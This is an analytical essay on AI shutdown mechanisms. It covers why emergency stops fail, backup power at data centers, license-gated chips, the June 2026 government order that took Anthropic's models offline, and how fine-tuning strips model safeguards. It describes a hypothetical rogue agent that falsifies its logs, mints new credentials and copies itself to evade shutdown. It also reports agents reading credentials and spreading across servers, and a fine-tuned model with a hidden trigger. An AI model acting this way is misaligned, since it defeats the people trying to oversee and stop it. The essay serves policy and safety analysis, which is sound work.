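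One event can disable several of the six rungs at once, so they are not six independent chances to stop an agent. If each of the first five failed one time in five, independently of the others, all five would fail together once in 3,125 cases. But if there were also a 5% chance that the agent obtained an administrator's credentials and could use them to disable all five, the chance that all five would fail would be at least 5%, more than 150 times as high.

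These numbers are invented, but Colgan and colleagues make the same argument without them. They list four ways in which measures short of a power cut can fail: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the agent has turned the company's own credentials and monitoring against it, or people cannot agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable system could cause any of these by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people in charge. A hostile system would be trying to cause all four together, so it would not be just very bad luck if they coincided.

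*An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece against the AI Kill Switch Act, opens with a scenario it attributes to science fiction, in which an AI changes the passwords on its own servers and locks out the people trying to stop it. Part of this is already plausible, since OpenAI's agents could read credentials from the company's security monitoring tool. A developer can reduce the danger by keeping its shutdown controls on a separate network with separate credentials, and by ensuring that someone can also reach the machines in person.

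Responders may act too slowly if they climb the ladder one rung at a time. OpenAI's agents spread through its servers in under 13 hours, so a company that spent a day on each rung would fall behind. CSET's approach handles this better because it matches the response to the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the provider might block an internet address, restrict access to the API, or block the software that turns the model into an agent. If an agent has escaped without its operator noticing, responders may need several broader measures at once, from companies that have never worked together.

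### A rogue agent in a leased data center

Colgan and colleagues use an imaginary case of moderate danger to show how the rungs fail. They chose a moderate danger because officials facing a threat to civilization might disregard legal obstacles. The agent is only moderately capable and runs on identifiable hardware, but no developer can shut down its software.

A developer licenses the weights of a closed frontier model to a mid-sized firm for private deployment. The firm fine-tunes the model for commercial cyber operations and runs it as an agent in a colocation data center, where companies lease capacity. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than defenders can. Throughout, it gives the firm falsified logs.

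The developer loses control when it signs the license, before the agent exists. The license restricts what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no way to operate or stop the fine-tuned agent, so the third rung is missing. This would be the easiest failure to prevent, since the developer could have required a remote stop as a condition of the license. Some customers would refuse that condition, because they choose private deployment to keep outside companies out of their systems.

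The next step is to revoke the agent's credentials. But the agent creates new ones under the firm's verified billing relationship, so they look like ordinary purchases by a paying customer, and nobody has a complete list of them. Even if the firm shut the agent down, hundreds of organizations would still have to search their own systems for accounts it had left behind.

Monitoring fails because the firm relies on records that the agent can alter. A log would be harder to falsify if it were kept on a separate machine where the agent could add entries but not change them. The data center or an internet carrier might also notice unusual traffic, but neither would have much reason to suspect a customer whose business is cyber operations.

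The firm could still stop the agent if somebody persuaded it that its logs were false. It controls the machines, and nothing in the story suggests it is malicious. If the firm refused, perhaps because the agent was bringing in money, the data center operator could cut off the leased machines. If the operator refused too, Colgan and colleagues expect that the realistic way to shut the agent down would be through the courts.

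The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have prepared anyone in this scenario. A mid-sized firm is unlikely to earn $500 million a year from the technology. The developer may well earn that much, but it doesn't operate this copy, and the data center only leases out capacity. SB 1047 would have limited the developer's shutdown duty to copies it controlled, so it would not have covered this one either. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

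They acknowledge that their scenario is generous in assuming that the agent cannot quickly set itself up elsewhere. Some agents seem able to move to almost any device. If an agent can do that faster than people can detect the move and issue an order, cutting the power is unlikely to work.

### Cutting the power

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut power to a running model quickly, although people often assume that someone could. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that power grid rules don't account for an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away. A court might eventually order the disconnection, but the process could take long enough for the model to copy itself.

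An immediate, legal shutdown order could still fail, because engineers build data centers to keep running when the grid fails. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, from the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes the usual arrangement. When the voltage drops, batteries take over instantly. They last only a short time, but long enough to start a backup generator. Some sites instead use a spinning flywheel to supply power while a diesel engine starts. Many data centers in the review also switch to backup power after about three disturbances within a minute, and stay on it until someone reconnects them by hand.

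Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site power kept data centers running without the grid. PJM, which operates the grid across a large part of the eastern United States, lists three sudden transfers to backup power in Dominion Energy's part of Virginia:

| Date | Approximate load that left the grid |
|---|---|
| July 10, 2024 | 1,500 megawatts |
| February 17, 2025 | 1,500 megawatts |
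| July 22, 2026 | 3,800 megawatts |

The 2024 event began when a component failed on a transmission line, causing six faults in 82 seconds. Each fault lasted less than a tenth of a second, but NERC found that about 1,260 megawatts of data centers left the grid at the third voltage drop and did not return for hours. In the 2026 event, a conductor came loose from its fitting. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, called it the largest such load transfer that PJM had experienced. Dominion's accompanying findings show that the voltage rose when the first data centers left, which caused more to leave, and that the customers returned within 30 minutes.

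These events are strong evidence that backup power takes over automatically, even for thousands of megawatts at once. They are weaker evidence about how a site would respond to a deliberate cutoff, because the data centers' own equipment disconnected them and their operators could reconnect them when they chose. Under a shutdown order, a site would eventually run out of fuel unless someone delivered more. But a generator with fuel for a day would still give an agent enough time to copy itself elsewhere if it needed only an hour.

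Officials could also send someone to switch off the generators, but anyone who can get into the building to do that can switch off the servers without the utility's help. Disconnecting the grid is therefore most useful when nobody can get inside, which is also when backup power is most likely to keep the servers running.

The effect on the grid is a smaller obstacle. A sudden loss of demand raises frequency and voltage, and large enough swings can damage equipment. In July 2026, PJM's operators brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, and the grid suffered no significant reliability problems. Disconnecting a single site of a few hundred megawatts would cause a much smaller imbalance.

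Officials already have some practice at moving data centers off the grid, but they did it to free up electricity for other customers while the data centers kept working. During a heat wave in July 2026, the Energy Department allowed the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the middle of the country, to push data centers onto their own generators (Spotlight PA, 2026). The department had issued the same kind of authorization for PJM six times since May.

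Some future sites won't depend on the grid at all. *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (Axios, 2026) cites a count of 12 projects, with 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, that would use on-site power as their main supply. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) describes two planned gas-powered sites in West Texas, one of 7.6 gigawatts for Amazon and one of about 2 gigawatts for Microsoft. Not all of this will be built, and one project has already run into trouble over its gas pipeline. But a government couldn't shut down an off-grid site by ordering a utility to cut its power.

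Colgan and colleagues identify five reasons a shutdown order could fail, including backup power, the difficulty of finding the hardware the agent is running on, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. They conclude that cutting a site off from the grid is at best a weak backstop.

### Chips that need a license to run

Chips that run only with authorization would avoid the problem of backup power. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that need a valid operating license. According to Axios, a chip without authorization would stop running, which would deprive an AI system of computing power. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley suggested a faster version to Hall, in which each data center chip would stop if it didn't receive a message from the authorities every minute.

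In a simple system, the licensing authority might issue a digital certificate that names a particular chip and an expiry date, and sign it with a secret key. Circuits inside the chip would check the signature and the date. To stop the chip, the authority would only have to withhold the next certificate. In Colgan and colleagues' scenario, withholding certificates could stop the agent even if the firm, the data center and the utility all refused to help, as long as the authority knew which chips to stop.

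A shorter license stops a chip sooner but makes it more vulnerable to server failures. With a 30-day license, a chip could run for up to 30 days after the authority decided to stop it, and for 15 days on average, which would be far too slow for the Hugging Face breach. A one-minute license would stop the chip almost at once, but if the authority's servers failed for two minutes, every chip that depended on them would stop, including those serving hospitals. Long licenses suit enforcing export rules or a ban on certain training runs, while an emergency switch needs short ones.

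Axios reports that versions of the technology already exist, but that CNAS considers them too weak to withstand sophisticated attempts to bypass them. A chip is much harder to protect than a server in a guarded building because its owner can work on it in a laboratory for months. Chips without the mechanism would also keep working. CNAS suggests that countries with access to advanced chips would need to coordinate so that all of the most advanced ones include the mechanism. In September 2026, Nitzberg still described the keep-alive signal as something engineers could build.

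The licensing authority would become a target. An attacker could steal its signing key to keep a rogue system licensed indefinitely, or block its messages to shut down everyone else. Because the authority would connect to thousands of data centers, an attacker could paralyze a country's computing without breaking into each one. Splitting the key among several organizations would make it harder to steal but could also slow down licensing.

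In *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, Castro (2024) objects that such controls could be costly for American chipmakers and make their products less competitive. He also expects users at home and abroad to worry that the U.S. government could unilaterally shut down their computing. The June 2026 order against Anthropic has probably made that worry more credible to foreign customers. If they respond by buying chips without the mechanism, the switch will reach fewer of the machines it was supposed to control.

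### Stopping safely and stopping fast

Cutting a machine's power is the fastest way to stop it, but that can destroy information and leave work in a dangerous condition. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that a kill switch is a set of actions that can "stop, isolate, and safely degrade an AI system". Isolating a system means cutting its connections while it keeps running, and degrading it safely means removing its abilities in an order that the people and software depending on it can handle.

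Stopping a training run abruptly loses little progress. If the developer saves a checkpoint every hour, it loses half an hour of work on average. On 100,000 chips, that is 50,000 chip-hours, which is expensive but minor compared with a run that lasts for months. Fear of losing progress is therefore a poor reason to let a suspicious run continue.

Shutting down a model is more dangerous when it is partway through an agent task. Suppose an agent is paying a company's 1,000 employees and stops after the first 400. If nobody knows where it stopped, restarting the task could pay 400 people twice, and abandoning it would leave 600 unpaid. An agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's patient records could leave some of them in neither the old system nor the new one. Developers can limit the damage by having ordinary software ensure that each step either finishes or has no effect, and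 record each step that finishes. A person or a backup system can then take over from the last completed step.

An emergency stop should give the agent no notice, and the software that cleans up afterward should be outside the agent's control. Telling an agent to finish what it is doing and then stop works if the agent is faulty but cooperative, but a hostile one could use the warning to copy itself, delete its logs or create new credentials.

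Preserving evidence also takes time. A server's working memory may hold the agent's latest instructions, its unfinished plans and the keys it was using, all of which is lost when the power goes off. If responders cut only the network connection, they keep the memory but leave the agent running, possibly with access to its own logs. A better method is to freeze the agent's software from outside, copy the memory and logs to storage the agent cannot reach, and then shut the machine down. But if an agent is damaging a hospital's systems, responders should cut it off by the fastest means available, even if evidence is lost.

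The AI Kill Switch Act's rule that a company must preserve the weights makes sense, because investigators also need them to find out why the model behaved as it did and whether its derivatives have the same fault. But the preserved weights can still be run, so the company has to store them where neither a thief nor an automatic restart can load them.

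## Who should be able to order a shutdown, and what would it cost?

Most arguments about who should control a shutdown concern bills that have not become law. The exception is the letter the U.S. Commerce Department sent Anthropic on June 12, 2026, after which two frontier models went offline worldwide for more than two weeks. In October, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier wrote in the legal publication Lawfare that, although lawmakers want kill switches, it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use one, what it would shut off, and when that would be justified. In June, officials decided all three questions in about a day.

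### The order of June 12

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power, then found a way to prompt Fable into identifying software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive took the findings to the Treasury Secretary, and that the order came after a 24-hour scramble.

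Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. Its central demand was that Anthropic obtain a license before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). That included people living in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, some of whom worked for Anthropic. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The letter did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone and asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for "all users in all regions", as LBC reported.

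| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | An executive order sets up voluntary testing before release and disclaims any licensing requirement. |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5. |
| June 12 | Commerce imposes the license requirement. Anthropic disables both models for all users. |
| June 23 | Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sues the government. |
| June 26 | Commerce lets a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. |
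| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls on both models. |
| July 1 | Anthropic makes Fable 5 available to the public again. |

Anthropic said Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Its older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed online, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, so most customers lost the best model but not the whole service. Security teams using Mythos lost a tool with no equal substitute. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that an order meant to stop cyberattacks hurt the people who defend against them.

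Mythos came back before Fable, even though Mythos had fewer safeguards. The government could name the organizations that used Mythos, which nobody could do for Fable's users. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the exemption covered the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. If the government had granted the same exemption on June 12, the defenders would not have gone two weeks without Mythos.

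### Two accounts of the danger

Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, publicly emphasized a flaw in the safeguards instead. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein relates Sacks's account in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Sacks said a trusted partner had shown that users could get past Fable's safeguards and make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, Anthropic refused, and the administration turned to export controls as a last resort.

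Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company had seen a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It later reported that several less capable models could find the same ones. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5.

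Anthropic ran these tests on its own product while it was losing business, so they aren't neutral evidence. But the government did not publish a technical case. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau that sent the letter, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own assessment of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler attributed such assessments to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's testing body. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers have since tested both the original and improved safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic has reported CAISI's view correctly, it is hard to see why the decision could not have waited for a weekend of testing, even though strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw.

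The dispute ended after Anthropic updated its software with a newly trained classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers. The classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Supporters of the order can fairly say that Anthropic had a much stronger reason to hurry once its product was offline. Still, the government could have ordered the update and left the models running in the meantime.

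### A power without rules

Commerce relied on an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. The department has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

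It is unclear whether the law allows this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, while the letter applied equally to Canadians, Germans and Russians. It is also unclear whether giving foreigners access to Fable counts as an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count, but only if the technology is released to them, and someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer without seeing the weights. Commerce could reply that a rival could use distillation to extract much of the technology from those answers. The essay responds that the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a release of its source code, even though people can sometimes work out the source code from the program.

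Rozenshtein is more willing to accept the legal theory and calls it at least facially plausible. The weights fit export law well, but they never left Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would mainly have affected the company's foreign staff. A case can also be made for controlling particular dangerous outputs. A ban on all foreign use is the hardest to defend, since export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software on American servers. The House passed a bill in January that would extend the controls to remote access.

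Rozenshtein's main criticism, which would stand even if a court upheld the order, is that it was a "standardless export letter". No statute specifies how dangerous a model must be before the government may withdraw it, what evidence officials need, or how a company can get the decision reversed. The worldwide ban also needed approval from fewer departments than an export license does. Kessler testified that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review license applications, did not have to approve the letter.

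Anthropic does not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wants a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) defends the AI Kill Switch Act on similar grounds, arguing that in June Washington had to improvise with a trade law that left it no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

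### Retaliation and leverage

Some people suspected the order was a punishment. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military used its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

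The government's treatment of OpenAI suggests otherwise. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 only to a short list of government-approved partners and complained that the government's reviews were unsustainable. Officials who wanted only to hurt Anthropic would not have held back its main competitor. They also lifted the controls in 18 days.

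The evidence doesn't establish retaliation, but nobody outside the government could rule it out, because officials had given no public reasons to check. This secrecy also hurts honest officials, since a justified order issued in secret looks the same as a vindictive one. In August, a federal court ruled for Anthropic on its due process claim against the Pentagon's designation, and found that the government had shown no urgency that would excuse skipping a hearing beforehand. A shutdown order will often have a stronger case for urgency than a procurement dispute, but after that ruling officials would be wise to write down why the order is urgent.

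An official who can order a shutdown can also use the threat of one to get developers to do things the law doesn't require. When Lutnick let some organizations use Mythos again, he noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Anthropic has promised early access to its most capable models, staff to help government testers, and a large allocation of computing power for them. These commitments may be good ones, and Anthropic says they build on nearly two years of cooperation. But Congress had not required them, and the June 2 executive order had called such testing voluntary. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow that order. A company that has seen a competitor lose its best model for 18 days may not feel free to decline the testing.

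### Who should decide?

The developer can act fastest and knows most about its own systems, but it loses money by stopping. The June dispute isn't a clear test of a developer's judgment. On Sacks's account, Anthropic kept selling a model it should have withdrawn, but on Anthropic's, it understood the technique better than the officials did. The clearer evidence is that OpenAI staff let the ExploitGym run continue after an alert. A developer should always be free to stop its own model without permission, but it shouldn't be the only one able to order a shutdown.

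A cabinet secretary can force a shutdown when a company refuses, and may have intelligence about foreign spies that no company has. In June, officials took about a day to act, which is fast for a government but too slow to stop agents like those that breached Hugging Face. Secretaries also have little technical expertise of their own and answer to a president who may have friends and enemies in the industry.

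Courts are more independent but slower. Legion filed its lawsuit 11 days after the order, and the order was no longer in effect a week later. A judge can do little in the first days of an emergency, but officials may be more careful about signing an order if they expect to have to justify it in court.

Rasser proposes an independent agency to evaluate frontier models. When someone reported an acute threat, it would have 72 hours to check the claim, could then impose a temporary order, and would have to issue a written determination within 30 days. The remedies would depend on the finding:

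- for a narrow way around the safeguards, a fix and closer monitoring;
- for a moderate increase in what criminals could do, narrower access and more logging;
- for a highly dangerous ability behind weak safeguards, temporary restrictions until the developer fixes them;
- for an acute threat to national security, an emergency order and a classified review.

If the agency had begun checking Amazon's claim when Lutnick's letter arrived, it would have finished three days later, on the Monday evening. If Anthropic's account is right, it would have found a narrow problem and ordered a fix. Three days is credible because the agency would be checking one specific claim against tests it had already run before release. But that is far too long to wait while an agent is breaking into other companies' computers. Rasser would build on CAISI, which has only about 30 staff and has received about $30 million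 in total since 2024. One estimate puts the cost of a properly equipped version at $84 million a year.

The AI Kill Switch Act leaves more to one person, the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would both issue the shutdown order and decide any appeal. If the bill's appeal deadlines had applied in June, Anthropic would have had until Sunday evening to ask for reconsideration, and the answer would have been due by the following Friday. The bill gives customers such as Legion no right to appeal.

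The default when officials do nothing matters more than the length of these deadlines. Under the bill, the order stays in force if the Secretary does nothing, while under Rasser's plan it lapses if the government misses its deadline. Rasser's rule is better for a case like June's, in which the evidence was disputed and nobody had shown any harm. But it would be dangerous after an incident like the Hugging Face breach, where a missed deadline could put a model back online before anyone understood what had gone wrong. A statute could combine the two by having an order lapse unless officials confirm it in writing, except where the model has already caused serious harm.

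Requiring several people to approve an order can reduce mistakes, depending on the details. Suppose each official approves 10% of unjustified shutdowns and refuses 10% of justified ones, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Unjustified shutdowns approved | Justified shutdowns refused |
|---|---|---|
| One official decides | 10% | 10% |
| Two officials must both agree | 1% | 19% |
| Any two of three must agree | 2.8% | 2.8% |

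Compared with letting one official decide alone, giving a second official a veto prevents most wrongful shutdowns but nearly doubles the number of necessary ones that don't happen. Requiring two votes out of three reduces both kinds of error. That improvement depends on the voters judging independently, and three members of the same cabinet may all make the same mistake if the president wants a particular answer. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary to consult other officials but doesn't let them block an order. An independent agency head or a judge would add more protection as a second voter than another cabinet member would.

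### The people who depend on the model

The CyberScoop opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* warns that AI agents are becoming part of banking, power grids and water systems, so a mandatory switch would become part of them too. A hospital that uses a model to sort incoming test results would have to go back to sorting them by hand at whatever hour the shutdown order arrived, possibly with fewer staff than before it bought the system.

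The June shutdown probably caused less disruption than shutting down an established model would, because Fable had been public for only three days and few organizations could have rebuilt essential work around it. Legion nevertheless told the court that the order had done it "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). This is a plaintiff's claim, and it seems strong for the loss of such a new product. The same claim would be much easier to believe from a hospital that had used the model for a year.

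Lieu replies that society puts kill switches in subways and factories and recalls dangerous cars and toys. But a stopped train is usually safe, and a car recall doesn't stop every car of that model immediately. An AI shutdown order can cut off every customer of a model at once, and some may be in the middle of work that is unsafe to abandon.

Falling back on an older model is a better answer, and Anthropic already does this on a small scale. When Fable's classifiers block a request, Opus 4.8 receives it instead. A developer could do the same for all requests after a shutdown if customers had tested their software with the older model beforehand. The fallback is safe only if the older model doesn't share the fault. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable. If that is right, moving everyone to Opus 4.8 would have kept customers working without removing the ability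 that worried the government, and the shutdown itself achieved little for the same reason.

Graduated measures could also have reduced the cost, but they need technical preparation as well as legal authority. The June order was narrower than a shutdown on paper, because Americans could have kept using both models if Anthropic had been able to identify them. But checking the nationality of hundreds of millions of people would have meant collecting their identity documents, which would have reduced their privacy. Officials will usually do better to restrict things that a developer can already control, such as particular accounts or types of request. Lieu describes the AI Kill Switch Act as "graduated by design", with a shutdown only when nothing less will do, but the text does not require the Secretary to try a restriction first.

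Advance notice would help customers prepare for a shutdown, but they had none in June. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the company to notify users only after an order is issued. Officials could often safely give a day's warning when the problem is a weakness that a criminal might find, but not when an agent is already causing damage or a spy would use the day to extract as much as possible. Even then, a developer could alert hospitals and utilities at the moment of the shutdown and have staff ready to help them switch over.

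Foreign customers may decide not to take the risk. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* argues that overly strict controls encourage buyers to turn to other suppliers, even inferior ones, and other countries to develop them. Rasser expects Chinese developers to benefit, since their models are cheaper and not far behind. In Europe, some people took the June order as proof that Washington could switch off their technology. Théodore Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, rejects that reading and thinks the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern. Americans also lost access, which supports his view of the motive. But a European bank choosing a supplier will care more about whether its model could disappear again than about why it did.

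### The switch as a target

The strongest claim is in the Washington Examiner's headline, which says a kill switch will cause doomsday instead of preventing it. CyberScoop's article gives a more detailed argument. It calls a mandatory switch a backdoor, meaning a deliberate weakness that attackers will look for. Its example is the Clipper Chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls and data while guaranteeing the government access. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip a year later.

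The comparison with the Clipper Chip is imperfect, as the article acknowledges, because a shutdown switch puts people's service at risk rather than their secrets. Also, under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials would send an order and the company's own staff would carry it out, so officials would not control the servers directly. Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide within hours using controls it already had, and any company that runs servers must be able to stop them. For models on a developer's own machines, the law would therefore add less of a new weakness than the word "backdoor" implies.

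The objection is stronger against a more powerful switch. A hostile state would want to capture a mechanism that could stop every copy of a model within a minute, including copies in hospitals and power companies. Developers can make capture harder by requiring two people with separate credentials to approve a full shutdown, while letting one person on duty pause a single account or test. Two approvals take longer, but one stolen password would no longer be enough to shut down a hospital's system.

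An attacker might also forge the order. In June, Anthropic had about 90 minutes on a Friday evening to act on an unprecedented letter. An employee who received a forged letter with the same deadline would be under great pressure to comply before checking it. Officials and developers could agree in advance on named contacts and a way to verify an order. The check would take minutes and cost very little.

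CyberScoop's article recommends mandatory adversarial testing, stronger security requirements and clear liability instead of a shutdown switch. These measures might make an emergency less likely, but they would not stop a model that was already doing harm.

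## How easily does fine-tuning remove a model's safeguards?

If a shutdown order cannot reach a copy of a model, that copy's safety depends entirely on the safeguards in its weights. In most published tests, a small amount of deliberate retraining has removed those safeguards.

### Why refusal training is fragile

Pre-training gives a model most of its knowledge, including knowledge of chemistry, biology and computer code. Refusal training comes later, uses far fewer examples, and mainly changes how the model responds to certain requests. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, points out that a system able to reason like a doctoral chemist will understand explosives. Its safeguards determine only whether it gives users that information.

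*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarizes three explanations researchers have offered for why refusals disappear so easily: safety training acts mostly on the first few words of an answer, it depends on a small share of the weights, and pre-training uses so much more data that further training lets the model drift back toward its earlier behavior. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism that routes dangerous requests to a refusal, which would also explain why developers can often restore the refusals afterwards. In all four explanations, the dangerous knowledge remains in the model after refusal training.

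Fine-tuning can therefore make a model more dangerous either by removing a refusal, which gives the user an ability the model already had, or by teaching the model a new ability. Removing a refusal usually takes few resources. Teaching a new ability tends to require expert data and much more computing power, and it may not work. If a model has no useful information about biological weapons, removing its refusals gives a person little help for that purpose.

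### The 2023 experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's hosted service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat using the weights Meta had published. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score the harmfulness of its answers from 1 to 5. The table shows how the share of answers with the most harmful score changed.

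| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% to 88.8% | 0.3% to 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% to 91.8% | 0.3% to 80.0% |
| Alpaca, a harmless general dataset | 5.5% to 31.8% | 0.3% to 16.1% |
| Dolly, another harmless dataset | 4.5% to 23.9% | 0.6% to 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 harmful examples for less than $0.20, whereas a company would have had to spend $10 million on fine-tuning to become a developer under SB 1047. The California Assembly committee had worried about fine-tuning with 50 to 100 examples, more than Qi and colleagues needed.

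### Open-weight models since then

Both of those models are now obsolete, but newer open-weight models have done little better. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) tested 21 of them, with up to 8 billion weights each, against nine kinds of tampering. For each combination of model and method, they tried 40 configurations and looked for the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They scored harm from 0 to 1, based on whether an answer complied with the request and how specific and convincing it was. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one method, including five that researchers had hardened against tampering.

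The limit on lost ability makes this result more credible. Without it, some retrained models looked very harmful but might have been too damaged to give practical help. A specific and convincing answer can still be wrong, though, so a high score doesn't show that the instructions would work.

Larger models cost more to modify, but the difference is small for a company or a determined criminal group. *Guardrails Under Test* cites a case in which less than $200 of fine-tuning on a single graphics card cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-weight model to roughly 1%. It also reports that people have removed safeguards from Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights. The process is less certain at that size and can damage the model's performance. Running such a model also takes more hardware than most people have at home, although anyone with enough machines could offer a version without safeguards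 as an online service.

The same article reports a pilot benchmark by Tech Against Terrorism, a group that works on terrorists' use of the internet. The group graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests related to terrorism. Two of the models, both versions without safeguards, complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

Most people who want a model without safeguards can download one that someone else has modified. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models uploaded to Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026 with their safeguards deliberately removed. Uploads averaged about 89 a month until software that automated the removal appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. Other users had compressed and republished these models 8,164 times, often in formats that run on an ordinary computer, so deleting the original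 uploads would not have removed the copies.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) had earlier found 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 on the same site. They averaged 15,461 downloads, but only about 8% had more than 10,000, so a small share of popular models raises the average.

Counts of stripped models overstate the danger if every such model is assumed to be for malicious use. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications that used or recommended stripped models, and general chatbots were the largest group. It classified 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.

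Some developers publish models with few safeguards to remove. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given. CAISI (2026) called the model's safeguards mixed and found that they allowed help with developing software exploits. This permissiveness helped Hugging Face when it used GLM-5.2 to analyze the July attack. A law that only made developers protect their existing safeguards would have required little of Z.AI in these areas. It would also need a standard for what models should refuse.

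### Fine-tuning through a developer's service

A company that offers hosted fine-tuning has good reason to check the customer's data and test the resulting model. According to *SafeTuneBed* (2025), providers don't normally repeat the expensive safety training after a customer's fine-tuning, so they assume the model will still refuse the requests it was originally trained to refuse.

In 2023, neither screening the training data nor testing the fine-tuned model was reliable. OpenAI's screening flagged none of the harmful examples that Qi and colleagues uploaded. The researchers also trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to behave badly only when a request contained a hidden trigger. It gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of ordinary test requests and to 63.3% of those with the trigger, so a provider that tested it only with ordinary requests would have thought it fairly safe.

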